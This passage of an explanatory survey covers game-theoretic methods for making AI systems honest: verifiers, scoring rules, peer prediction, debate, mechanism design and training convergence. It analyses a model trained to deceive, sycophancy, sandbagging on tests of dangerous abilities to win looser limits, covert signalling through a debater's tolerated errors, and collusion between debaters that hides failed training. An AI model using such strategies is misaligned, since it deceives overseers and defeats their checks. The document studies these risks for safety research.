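For instance, a model might claim that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and add that 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84. The verifier checks the equation and that 6 divides both numbers. The equation implies that any number dividing both 84 and 30 also divides 6, so no larger common divisor exists. This check works on every input, however clever or dishonest the model is.

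Let *s* be the largest probability with which the verifier accepts a wrong answer. If a model convinces the verifier on a share β of questions, the model is right on at least β − *s* of them. For example, a model that passes 95% of the time with *s* at 1% is right at least 94% of the time. The 1% limit also holds on each question separately, which is more useful. The model's success rate is only an average over questions, but each failure to convince the verifier is visible as a rejected answer.

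Amit and colleagues propose training such models either on transcripts of successful proofs or by rewarding the model when the verifier accepts. They describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which is now common, as an implementation of the second method. The comparison holds only where the check is sound. For example, a program can pass its software tests and still have a bug that no test covers. And nobody can write human judgement down as a verifier program, which is also a problem for the single-prover proofs discussed earlier.

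### Paying for honest forecasts

When the truth comes out later, a designer can reward honest probabilities without any verifier, using a proper scoring rule. This is a formula that gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting its actual belief. Suppose a model believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, and that its score is −(X − *q*)², where X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. By its own lights, its expected score is:

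E[−(X − *q*)²] = −(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is highest when *q* = *p*. A model that assigns a probability of 70% has an expected score of −0.21 if it reports 70% and −0.30 if it reports 100%. Other reasonable-looking scores can reward exaggeration. With a score of −|X − *q*|, the same model's expected score would be −0.42 for reporting 70% and −0.30 for reporting 100%.

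The calculation assumes that the report does not affect the event. Suppose a model forecasts whether a bank will fail. If the model publishes a figure below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it publishes 50% or more, they withdraw their money and the bank has a 95% chance of failing. Forecasts of 10% and 95% are both accurate, but the 95% forecast has a higher expected score (about −0.05, compared with −0.09) because the outcome is more certain after a bank run. The rule therefore rewards the model for publishing the forecast that makes the bank likely to fail.

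AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists what to reward in such cases as an open problem. As a partial remedy, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed in 2017 to withhold some forecasts at random and score only those. The model then gains nothing by causing a bank run, but it forecasts what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. If the bank has a 60% chance of failing when no forecast is published, publishing "60%" starts the run and makes the forecast far too low.

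### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Often no outcome settles a question. In those cases, peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, can score each respondent by how well its report predicts another respondent's report.

Suppose two models each read a study and judge whether it is flawed. Half of all studies are flawed, and each model is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If one model finds a flaw, the other will find one too with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If it finds none, the probability is 32%. The designer treats a report of "flawed" as a 68% forecast that the other model will report a flaw, and a report of "sound" as a 32% forecast, then applies the squared score to the forecast.

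| What the other model does | Score for an honest report | Score for the opposite report | Score for always reporting "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | −0.22 | −0.35 | −0.28 |
| Always reports "sound" | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.10 |

If the other model is honest, a model gets the most reward by being honest too, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if the other model always reports "sound", a model gets the most reward by doing the same, and this useless equilibrium gives both models more reward than the honest one. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of the original method.

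*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) instead uses a version that rewards information. A separate "expert" model estimates the probability of the second answer before and after seeing the first. The first model's reward is the increase in log-probability. In the example, honest reports get an average reward of 0.07 and constant reports get zero. If all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. But another equilibrium can give the same reward. If both models swap "flawed" and "sound", and the expert learns the new meaning, each answer still carries the same information about the other.

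Qiu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. To reverse this, they trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. It also worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. Direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

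These results are encouraging, but only one of the four participants that supplied the answers was told to deceive. The theorems also cover only one participant deviating while the others stay honest, not collusion. A second theorem does not assume a shared prior, but it requires a large, varied pool of models. On a four-choice question, it needs about 720 participants and 720 experts for a tolerance of 0.1 with 95% confidence, even if its two measures of how much beliefs can vary add up to only 1. The training experiment had four participants and one expert.

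*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses samples from a single model as the peers. Sycophancy here means changing an answer to suit the user. The model answers a true-or-false question 64 times, and each time also predicts how people will answer. The Bayesian Truth Serum method rewards answers that are more common than predicted. If 60% of the answers are "true" but every prediction was 75%, each "true" scores log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 and each "false" scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The model also gets a separate reward for accurate predictions.

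This favours honesty because a respondent's own view is evidence about what others think, so respondents who hold a view expect it to be more common than other respondents do. The average prediction therefore tends to underestimate how common each honestly held view is. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in very large groups a sycophantic answer earns less than an honest one. In their main experiment, the share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

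The theory explains only part of this result. Mytsyk and colleagues tested four reward schemes that all have an honest equilibrium, but only two reduced sycophancy. In one of the schemes that failed, no other equilibrium had a higher reward than the honest one, while in one that worked, another equilibrium did. They conjecture that rewarding rarer answers more is what matters. They do not prove that training reduces sycophancy. If all 64 answers and predictions agree, every reward is zero and training stops, and two of their runs ended in such a state.

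Similar methods could improve the human data that models train on. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, score a person's ranking by how many pairs of items it orders the same way as a randomly chosen peer's. They prove that, under several standard models of how people form rankings, a truthful ranking is at least as likely as an untruthful one to reach any given reward.

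Peer prediction is meant to make models honest in the ordinary sense of reporting what they believe, whereas the debate theorems are about correct answers. If every model in the pool shares a misconception, peer prediction rewards them for reporting it.

### An objective with an honest optimum

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain observations instead of pursuing goals or trying to please people. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities.

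The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, which weighs each theory by its prior probability and by how well it predicted the data. Suppose one theory implies that 80% of a drug's trials succeed, another implies 50%, and both start out equally likely. After four successes, the weights are proportional to 0.8⁴ and 0.5⁴, so the first theory has a probability of 87%. The correct forecast for the next trial is 0.87 × 80% + 0.13 × 50%, or 76%. A suitable objective has this answer as its unique optimum, so a network at the optimum could not shift its answers towards a goal of its own.

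Even at the optimum, the answer is only as good as the prior and the data. If no theory under consideration is close to the truth, or the data are misleading, the posterior can assign high probability to a wrong answer. There are also far too many possible theories to list, so a neural network has to approximate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power makes this approximation more accurate, which would make the system safer as it grows.

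A finite training run gives a weaker assurance. With a logarithmic score, the average shortfall from the optimum measures how far the network's probabilities are from the posterior. If the network matches the posterior on 99% of questions but reports a probability of 1% instead of 50% on the rest, the average shortfall is only about 0.016. If those remaining questions ask whether a planned action would cause a disaster, the network badly understates the risk despite the low average. The average-case theorems for debate have the same weakness, and here no opponent looks for the bad questions.

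### What each approach takes for granted

| Approach | What someone must be able to check | Main demand on computation | Independence between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned verifier | Answers to the training questions | The prover must find convincing wrong answers, so that the verifier learns to reject them | The prover must not be able to predict the verifier's mistakes too well |
| Hand-written verifier | Every accepted proof, by a program that someone has proved sound | The model must find proofs as well as answers | None |
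| Proper scoring rule | The outcome, which the forecast must not influence | Little beyond making the forecast | None |
| Peer prediction | Nothing | Many answers to each question | Errors must not coincide, and models must not collude |
| Scientist AI | The quality of the data and the prior | The network must approximate a posterior over a vast number of theories | None |

Peer prediction is the only one of these games that needs no ground truth, and it depends most on independence. In the example with the two models, the average reward for honest reports was 0.07 when errors were independent. If the models were copies that made exactly the same errors, each answer would predict the other perfectly, and the reward would rise about tenfold to log 2, or 0.69, even though the models would still be right only 80% of the time. AISI lists the precise definition of independence that such methods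 need as another open problem. Language models train on much of the same text, so a pool of them could fall well short of the independence required.

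## What does economic theory say about an AI that has aims of its own?

The debate proofs assume that each player wants the reward the designer has set. Economists usually take an informed sender's preferences as given and ask what it will reveal to a less informed receiver who must make a decision. AISI hopes to apply such models to AI systems whose aims differ from their users'. It notes that, unlike in most of economics, training can change the sender's preferences in response to what the sender says.

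A second aim matters even if the AI also wants the reward. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debater can usually win in many ways and can choose among them for its own reasons. In the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice states probabilities, the judge tolerates small errors. Alice can choose her errors to convey information about an unrelated matter, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict stays correct.

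### Advice, evidence and persuasion

The basic model of advice is "cheap talk", which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver cannot check it. Suppose an AI knows the right size for a budget, while the user knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The user's loss is the squared distance between the chosen budget and the right one. The AI's loss is the squared distance between the chosen budget and one that is 0.05 higher than the right one.

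Exact advice cannot be credible here. If the user believed the AI's figure, the AI would add 0.05, the user would learn to subtract it, and the AI would add more. Vague advice can be credible. In the most informative equilibrium, the AI sends one of three messages:

| Message | Right budget lies between | User chooses |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 and 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Medium" | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.300 |
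| "High" | 0.467 and 1 | 0.733 |

When the right budget is 0.133, the AI would like 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.300, so it is indifferent between saying "low" and "medium". Each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.2 here. A fourth range would not fit, and with a bias of 0.25 or more, even two ranges would not fit. In another equilibrium, the user ignores the AI and the AI has no reason to say anything useful.

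The user's average loss is 0.083 with no advice and 0.016 with the three messages. If the user let the AI set the budget, the loss would be 0.0025. So when the bias is small and known, handing over the decision is better than asking for advice, though nobody knows a real AI's bias this precisely.

The result is very different when the receiver can check the evidence. In Paul Milgrom's 1981 disclosure model, the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose an AI has measured the quality of its own work on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants the user to think well of it. If the user took silence to mean average quality, every AI with a result above 0.5 would show it. The user would then take silence to mean an average of 0.25, so every AI above 0.25 would show its result too, and the same reasoning would repeat for lower results. In the end, only an AI with a result of 0 has nothing to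 gain by showing it. Economists call this "unravelling".

Full disclosure depends on the user knowing that the AI has the evidence. If there is a 50% chance that the AI never made the measurement, the user can't tell whether a silent AI is hiding a bad result or has none to report, and at equilibrium the AI hides every result below about 0.41. Requiring an AI to log all its tests could therefore do more for honesty than asking it to be candid.

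In the third model, Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to how it will gather and report evidence. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 example is a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Those innocents make up another 30% of all defendants, so the judge convicts 60%, half of whom are innocent.

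The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and draws the right conclusion from it, but is right only 70% of the time, which is no better than acquitting everyone. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the information without lying. The assumption of commitment seems more natural for a language model than for a prosecutor, because a developer fixes the model's weights before anyone uses it.

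### A judge with limited patience

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied debates where the evidence is checkable but the judge has time for only part of it. They model the world as a long list of features, and the answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. The debaters know every feature and take turns revealing them until each has revealed N. The judge updates correctly on each revealed feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. A debater scores higher the closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate, relative to its opponent's answer.

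If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal them all, and every equilibrium gives the true answer. With N + 1 features, this can fail. Suppose the question is whether an even number of four switches are on, and each debater can reveal three features. If one debater reveals three switches, the other can talk about something else, and the judge stays at 50% because the answer still depends on the last switch. Both debaters therefore answer "50%", which is always off by 50 percentage points. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that takes the honest one several turns to rebut.

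Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the result depends on who speaks last. If swapping the order changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But a debate can also fail to track the truth when the order makes no difference, as in the switches example.

It also makes no difference when each feature is an independent piece of evidence. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, ten pieces of evidence each double the odds in its favour, and four each halve them. The full evidence gives odds of 64 to 1, or 98%. But with four turns each, the debaters cancel out and the judge ends at 50%, because the side with more evidence has no turns left to present its other six pieces.

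Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, found a way around this. They assume that the debaters care only about winning, that the judge can verify each argument, and that the judge announces in advance a rule for picking the winner. In their example, a politician asks two economists to each present four historical cases on the effects of raising the minimum wage. One side has 32 supporting cases to choose from and the other has 8, but the politician does not know which side has more.

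The politician can ask for something irrelevant, such as countries whose names have seven letters. The side with more cases is more likely to have some that fit. To do this systematically, the politician can rank all possible sets of four cases randomly for each side, and the side whose submission ranks higher wins. The stronger side has 35,960 sets to choose from and the weaker side has 70, so the weaker side wins only about 0.2% of the time.

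If each economist also knows which cases the other has, the politician can do better by randomly highlighting about one in 220 sets for each economist. A highlighted set beats any set that isn't highlighted, and a coin tossed in advance decides between each pair of highlighted sets. The weaker side usually has no highlighted set, while the stronger side has about 162 and can pick one that wins. Heckett and Conitzer prove that this brings the error below 0.004%.

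They also prove that deciding whether a given debate has a rule that never errs is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method for finding perfect rules. The larger difficulty for AI is that these rules reward having many arguments. They work if the right side usually has far more, but a language model can produce any number of slightly different arguments for anything.

### Competition between AIs with different aims

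The debaters in these models only want to win. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers AIs that care about what the user does after talking to them. In its main example, a doctor consults several medical AIs that each want good treatment but also favour their own developer's drugs.

The model is a Stackelberg game in which each provider first commits to a rule for how its AI will converse, and the user then responds. The key assumption is that some weighted average of the AIs' utilities, plus a constant, is always within ε of the user's utility, which can hold even if no single AI is well aligned. Geometrically, the user's utility lies near the "convex hull" of the AIs' utilities.

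Suppose two drug companies each have an AI that advises a doctor. Each AI's utility is the patient's benefit, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug and minus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes the rival's. The 0.3 terms cancel, so the two utilities average to exactly the patient's benefit. Now suppose both AIs withhold information, which lowers the patient's benefit by 0.1 on average. If either AI revealed everything, the doctor would make the best choice, and that choice would be the same whichever AI revealed the information. The AIs' combined utility would rise by 0.2, so at least one of them would gain by revealing everything. Withholding information therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

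Under the general theorem, the user does at most 2ε worse in every Nash equilibrium than with a perfectly aligned AI. This assumes that such an AI could tell the user the best action. Collina and colleagues drop this assumption for a user who tests all the AIs and then uses only the best one. They also relax it for a user who honestly reports an estimate of each option's value as the conversation goes on, but their bound for this case is very loose. With two options, estimating both values to within 0.1 with 99% probability would take up to 600 trillion rounds.

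To test the key assumption, they wrote 100 variations of a prompt asking a language model to rate films, and compared the ratings with average human ones. The best weighted combination had about 75% less squared error than the best single variation, but a plain average did worse than that variation. On ethical judgements the reduction was about 52%, but a language model given another prompt stood in for the human. They also computed equilibria of small games with up to six AIs. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second AI usually helped a lot.

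These experiments support the theorem only mildly, because they measure average error, while the theorem requires the match to hold for every action in every situation. If the AIs' errors were independent and averaged zero, a simple average of enough AIs would produce the match. With ten actions, 100 situations and an ε of 0.05, the bound requires about 2,400 AIs. But no weighted average removes a bias that all the AIs share. For example, if every provider wants people to rely more on chatbots, competition between them will not correct that bias.

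Competition can also produce strange results when the AIs share a small preference for the user to be wrong. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a toy debate over a question with two possible answers. The agents all know the right answer. They answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and then present evidence. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer. Otherwise the larger group wins, and the right answer wins a tie because it is slightly easier to argue for. The human credits one agent from the winning group at random, and each agent mainly wants that credit.

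With two agents, the second always tells the truth. If the first has lied, the second wins the debate and all the credit by contradicting it, but would get only half the credit by agreeing. If the first has told the truth, the second would lose by lying. The first agent foresees this, so it also tells the truth.

With three agents, there are no ties. If the first two disagree, the third decides the outcome, and it picks the lie because it slightly prefers the human to be wrong. The second agent therefore does better by lying whatever the first has said. The first would then be the only one telling the truth if it were honest, so all three lie. Sornwanee proves that these agents all tell the truth when their number is even and all lie when it is odd. If the agents instead slightly prefer the human to be right, but the truth is slightly harder to argue for, they all tell the truth when their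 number is odd and all lie when it is even.

Adding one agent to this debate turns a perfectly honest system into a perfectly dishonest one, even though the agents have almost the same aims as ordinary debaters. A designer who does not know the direction of the agents' small preferences therefore cannot tell how many agents to use. Nobody would build this exact debate, and the theorem assumes that the preferences and the difference in evidence are small.

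### Rules for an AI whose aims are unknown

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules that produce a desired outcome. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply it to an AI whose preferences, abilities and information are unknown to the designer. The designer sets rewards or permissions based on a report from the AI, such as its score on a test. An AI can hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, but it cannot fake an ability it lacks.

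A revelation principle proved for AIs with their own aims states that any outcome a designer can achieve with some set of rules can also be achieved with rules under which the AI reports honestly and then does as it is told. These rules have to deter the AI from combining a false report with disobedience, such as pretending to be weak to get lax supervision and then doing something dangerous.

A second theorem identifies which behaviour rewards can support. Call each combination of preferences, abilities and information a type. Let G_t(u) be what an AI of type t would get under the rewards meant for type u, before any fixed bonus for reporting u. Then for every cycle of types t₁, t₂, …, t_K, where each can imitate the next and the last can imitate the first, we need:

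Σ [G_{t_k}(t_k) − G_{t_k}(t_{k+1})] ≥ 0

When each type in a cycle imitates the next, the bonuses cancel out, so no bonuses can remove a positive total gain from imitation. A similar condition applies to what each type does with information that arrives after its report. For any fixed plan of behaviour, a computer can efficiently check whether suitable rewards exist.

The budget example illustrates their analysis of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance on tests. The AI now spends the money itself, and the designer can only set a spending limit. A weak model can spend at most 0.8 and a strong one up to 1, and the two are equally likely.

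| | Weak model overspends by | Strong model overspends by | Ideal limits (weak, strong) | Best achievable limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger is worse aligned | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.71 for both |
| Stronger is better aligned | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.9 |

In the first row, the designer wants to restrict the strong model more tightly than the weak one. But the strong model could fail the test on purpose to get the looser limit, so the designer has to give both models the same limit and the test is useless. In the second row, the strong model has an incentive to pass and the weak one can't, so the test works perfectly.

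AI companies' safety policies typically impose stricter conditions on models that score higher on tests of dangerous abilities, which gives a misaligned model a reason to score badly. These policies fit the first row of the table, where Bergemann and colleagues prove that no system of limits based on test scores can beat a single limit for all models. The proof assumes that a model can underperform undetected, so methods that expose hidden abilities would help.

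Uncertainty about an AI's bias also lowers the best limit. If every type has the same abilities, and the biases are not too large, the best limit is 1 − √(m² + v), where m is the average bias and v is its variance. The best limit is therefore 0.7 both for a known bias of 0.3 and for a bias that is equally likely to be 0.06 or 0.42, even though the second averages only 0.24.

The positive results are much stronger with several AIs. If different types of AI always hold different beliefs about the other AIs, the designer can use peer scoring to get honest reports and then support any behaviour the AIs are capable of. A monitor that does not know the right action can also regulate a stronger AI, as long as it can see that AI's bias. In the budget model, the designer can offer the monitor a set of reward schemes from which a monitor with any bias will pick one that makes the stronger AI do exactly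 what the user wants.

Bergemann and colleagues describe the result about beliefs as a benchmark, which seems right. It assumes that rewards of any size can be given at no cost, and that the AI adds them to its own preferences and acts on the total. Training, however, uses rewards to change a model rather than to pay it. The results about limits are easier to apply because software can enforce a spending limit whatever the model's preferences.

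### When an unknown action could be a disaster

A designer may not know everything an AI is able to do. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll studied the human version of this problem, in which an employer knows only some of the things a worker could do and wants the contract with the best guaranteed result. Carroll proved that the best such contract pays the worker a fixed share of output.

Suppose the employer knows of one method that produces 100 and costs the worker 20 in effort. If the worker receives a share *s* of the output, this method leaves the worker with 100*s* − 20. The worker will use an unknown method only if it leaves them at least as well off, so its output must average at least 100 − 20/*s*. This holds for any method because the contract ties the worker's gain to the employer's. The employer's guarantee is highest, at about 31, when the worker's share is about 45%.

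AISI notes that the result assumes no action can do severe harm. In the example, output can never fall below zero and the worker never has to pay the employer. Suppose the worker also has a secret method that takes no effort and has a 90% chance of producing 300, but a 10% chance of losing 10,000. With a 45% share of any positive output, the worker earns about 121 on average, compared with about 25 from the known method, while the employer loses about 850 on average. Making the worker share the losses would fix the incentive, but nobody can collect damages from an AI after a catastrophe. AISI lists as an open problem how to design the best contract for this case, where reducing the chance of harm also makes the AI less useful.

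### If the players collude

Two debaters in a zero-sum game cannot both gain reward by cooperating, so they would collude only if they shared an aim outside the game, such as getting people to believe a particular falsehood. In the toy game where Bob checks or accepts Alice's answer, a colluding Bob would accept a wrong answer and get −2 instead of the 2 he would get by checking.

The debate theorems remain true in this case, but they no longer apply, because Bob is not playing close to his best reply. Unless the models can resist being trained, ordinary training should correct this, because Bob loses reward for every lie he lets through. But the trainers might not notice the problem, because the warning sign of failed training in prover-estimator debate is a low average payoff for Alice, and a Bob who helps her would keep that payoff high.

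The same protocol also makes collusion easier if trainers follow Irving's advice to use the same or similar models for both roles. Two copies of a model probably share any hidden aim, and they may be able to coordinate without communicating. AISI adds that AIs might show each other their code or reasoning, which would make their promises more credible than people's.

The half of Sornwanee's result in which the agents are honest would fail if they could make credible promises. Two agents who both lie share the credit equally, just as they do when both tell the truth, and they also satisfy their slight preference for the human to be wrong. Both would rather lie together, and they stay honest only because the second agent would be tempted to take all the credit by contradicting the first one's lie. If the second agent could commit to repeating the first one's answer, both would lie.

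The theorem about competing AIs covers only one AI changing its strategy at a time, but its conclusion can also hold when the AIs coordinate. If the user's utility is exactly a weighted average of the AIs' utilities, any outcome that is worse for the user than full disclosure is also worse for at least one AI in that average. The AIs would therefore never all agree to stop disclosing, and one AI that keeps disclosing is enough to keep the user fully informed. Side payments could lead them to agree when the weights are unequal, because an AI with a small weight might gain more than an AI with a large weight loses.

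For mechanisms with several AIs, Bergemann and colleagues prove only that honest play is an equilibrium. There may be many others, and they leave the deterrence of collusion to future work. Debate has a simpler defence against collusion, because a short program can play Bob in the protocol by Li and colleagues, which leaves Alice no other debater to collude with. She could then collude only with the judge, and only if a model stands in for the human.

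## Does training reach the equilibrium that the proofs describe?

The debate theorems describe how players behave at an equilibrium. Applying them to a trained model also requires showing that some algorithm can find the equilibrium with a feasible amount of computation, and that gradient descent, the algorithm people use to train neural networks, does find it. Gradient descent changes a network's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that most improves its score.

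An equilibrium can exist without training ever reaching it. Chess has an optimal strategy, and searching every possible game would find it, but no computer could finish the search. In prover-estimator debate, the proof that a good Bob (the estimator) exists relies on a procedure that nobody can run. *Learning Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, lists as an open question whether some critical learning rate would make debate training converge to honesty.

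### Average play can settle while current play circles

No-regret learning is the best-understood way to reach an equilibrium. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned per round by playing the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A learner is called no-regret if its regret shrinks towards zero over time, whatever its opponent does.

Suppose Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game many times, Alice earns an average of *v* per round, and each player has a regret of 0.01. Bob's average strategy mixes his strategies in the proportions he used over the whole run. No strategy earns Alice more than *v* + 0.01 against this mixture, or her regret would be higher. By the same reasoning, her average strategy earns her at least *v* − 0.01 whatever Bob does. If both play their averages, each can therefore gain at most 0.02 by switching. The averages form an approximate equilibrium whose tolerance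 is the sum of the two regrets.

The players' current strategies may never settle, however. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Alice wins a point from Bob if the coins match and loses one to him if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which Alice's and Bob's probabilities of heads exceed one half, so that her expected payoff is 4*ab*. If both continuously follow the gradient of their own payoff, *a* changes at a rate of 4*b* and *b* at a rate of −4*a*. Then *a*² + *b*² stays constant, so the point (*a*, *b*) moves around a circle centred on the equilibrium. When Bob favours heads, Alice shifts towards heads, so Bob shifts towards tails. Alice then does the same, and Bob shifts back. Over a full lap, both show heads exactly half the time on average, but their current strategies never get closer to the equilibrium.

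Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that a family of standard no-regret methods can cycle in continuous time. If a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even while regret falls quickly. Real training moves in separate steps, which makes plain gradient learning worse. In matching pennies, if the length of each step is a tenth of the players' current distance from the equilibrium, they spiral outwards and that distance doubles in about 140 steps.

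The rate of honest answers can also cycle. In the toy debate where the designer penalizes Bob for checking right answers, Alice is wrong 20% of the time at the only equilibrium. If she starts at 35% and Bob starts at his equilibrium rate of checking, her error rate swings between 5% and 35% indefinitely. Without the penalty, Bob never gains by checking less, so he doesn't cut back, and Alice's error rate falls to zero and stays there.

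The debate theorems rule out a lasting swing of this kind for no-regret learners. Their average play approaches an equilibrium, so Alice's error rate, averaged over the run, must become small. An error rate can't be negative, so if its average is small, it can be high only rarely. If the average is 2%, for example, at most a fifth of the models produced during the run can be wrong more than 10% of the time.

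A player uses its average strategy by drawing one of its past policies at random before each game and following it to the end, which is different from averaging network weights (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*). *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls averaging "prohibitive" for language models, because it means storing and running every past version. If honesty is all that matters, a developer could instead pick the stopping point at random and keep only that model, whose expected error rate equals the average. But developers normally want the final model, and these theorems do not rule out that training ends when the model's error rate is high.

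### Making the latest strategy converge

Other learning methods do bring the latest strategy to equilibrium, a property called last-iterate convergence. In the extra-gradient method, each player takes a trial step and uses the gradient there to take the real step from its original position. In matching pennies, with the same step size as before, this halves the distance to the equilibrium in about 140 steps. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reports that extra-gradient and a related "optimistic" method converge in zero-sum games where the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. Several variants of multiplicative weights, another standard no-regret method, do not.

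The players' latest strategies can converge slowly if each player sees only its own payoffs. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that their error then cannot in general shrink faster than T^(−1/4) over T rounds, compared with T^(−1/2) for their average strategies. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the averages and 100 million for the latest strategies. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) nearly achieves the T^(−1/4) rate by having players stay close to their running averages. If the players also see each other's actions, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) achieves T^(−1/2) for the latest strategies. Debate fits this case because the transcript shows what both sides did.

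All these results assume that the game stays the same. Fiez and Sim (2021), in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, showed that if the payoffs change periodically, even average play may fail to converge, although the equilibrium stays the same. Developers change the payoffs when they change the mix of questions during training or retrain a model that acts as judge.

The closest results for language models come from a simpler game, in which a model tries to give answers that people prefer to those of other versions of itself. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a method whose final policy converges without storing past policies, provided the policy is represented as a table of probabilities. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proved that the final policy also converges, with high probability, for policies with adjustable parameters, and used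 a practical version of its method to train language models. This game compares finished answers, whereas a debater also has to learn how to reply to an opponent.

### When the strategies are network weights

Standard convergence proofs cover games like matching pennies, where each player's payoff is linear in its probability of playing heads, but not games between neural networks, where the payoff is a complicated function of the weights.

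If a single network minimises a fixed loss, each small enough step lowers the loss. The loss can't fall forever, so the network ends up near a stationary point, where no small change helps much. Two networks, Alice and Bob, in a zero-sum game have no shared quantity that falls with every step, because Bob's steps can undo Alice's.

In the worst case, finding an approximate stationary point is much harder with two players than with one. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that the two-player problem is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves a hardness result that doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about complexity. It covers algorithms that can learn about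 a smooth game only by querying payoffs and gradients. In the worst case, such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the number of variables or in 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance, while a single player needs only about 1/ε² queries.

Even a stationary point would not be enough for the debate theorems. It guarantees only that neither debater can gain by changing its weights slightly, but the theorems require that neither can gain by switching to any other policy. If Bob would have to learn a new technique to expose Alice's lies, the two could be at a stationary point while she lies all the time. Finding a global equilibrium is NP-hard in general, as *A first-order method for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems under a local Kurdyka-Lojasiewicz condition* (2025) notes.

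Hardness proofs use games built to be hard, and real games may be easier. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) recovers the 1/ε² rate for two-player games that satisfy a regularity condition near certain points. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) gave what they believe is the first proof that gradient training of two-layer networks reaches a global equilibrium. In their method, the players take turns updating because simultaneous updates can diverge.

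Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's proof requires a "hidden" simple game, in which the payoff can be complicated as a function of the weights but must be well behaved as a function of the networks' outputs. The networks' width must also grow as the cube of the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples of 100 numbers each, the formula gives about 10 million units per layer, ignoring constants. The paper mentions AI debate as a motivation, but large language models have many more layers than the networks in the proof and are far narrower relative to their training data.

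Ordinary training methods often do better in practice than the theory suggests. Rudolph and colleagues carried out 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, including liar's dice and versions of noughts and crosses where players can't see each other's moves. They measured how much a perfect opponent could win from each trained policy. Methods derived from algorithms with convergence proofs did not outperform well-tuned ordinary policy gradients, including PPO, which developers also use for language models. The ordinary methods reward some randomness and limit the size of each update. This probably helps, since in matching pennies even a weak pull towards 50–50 makes the players' strategies spiral inward instead of circling.

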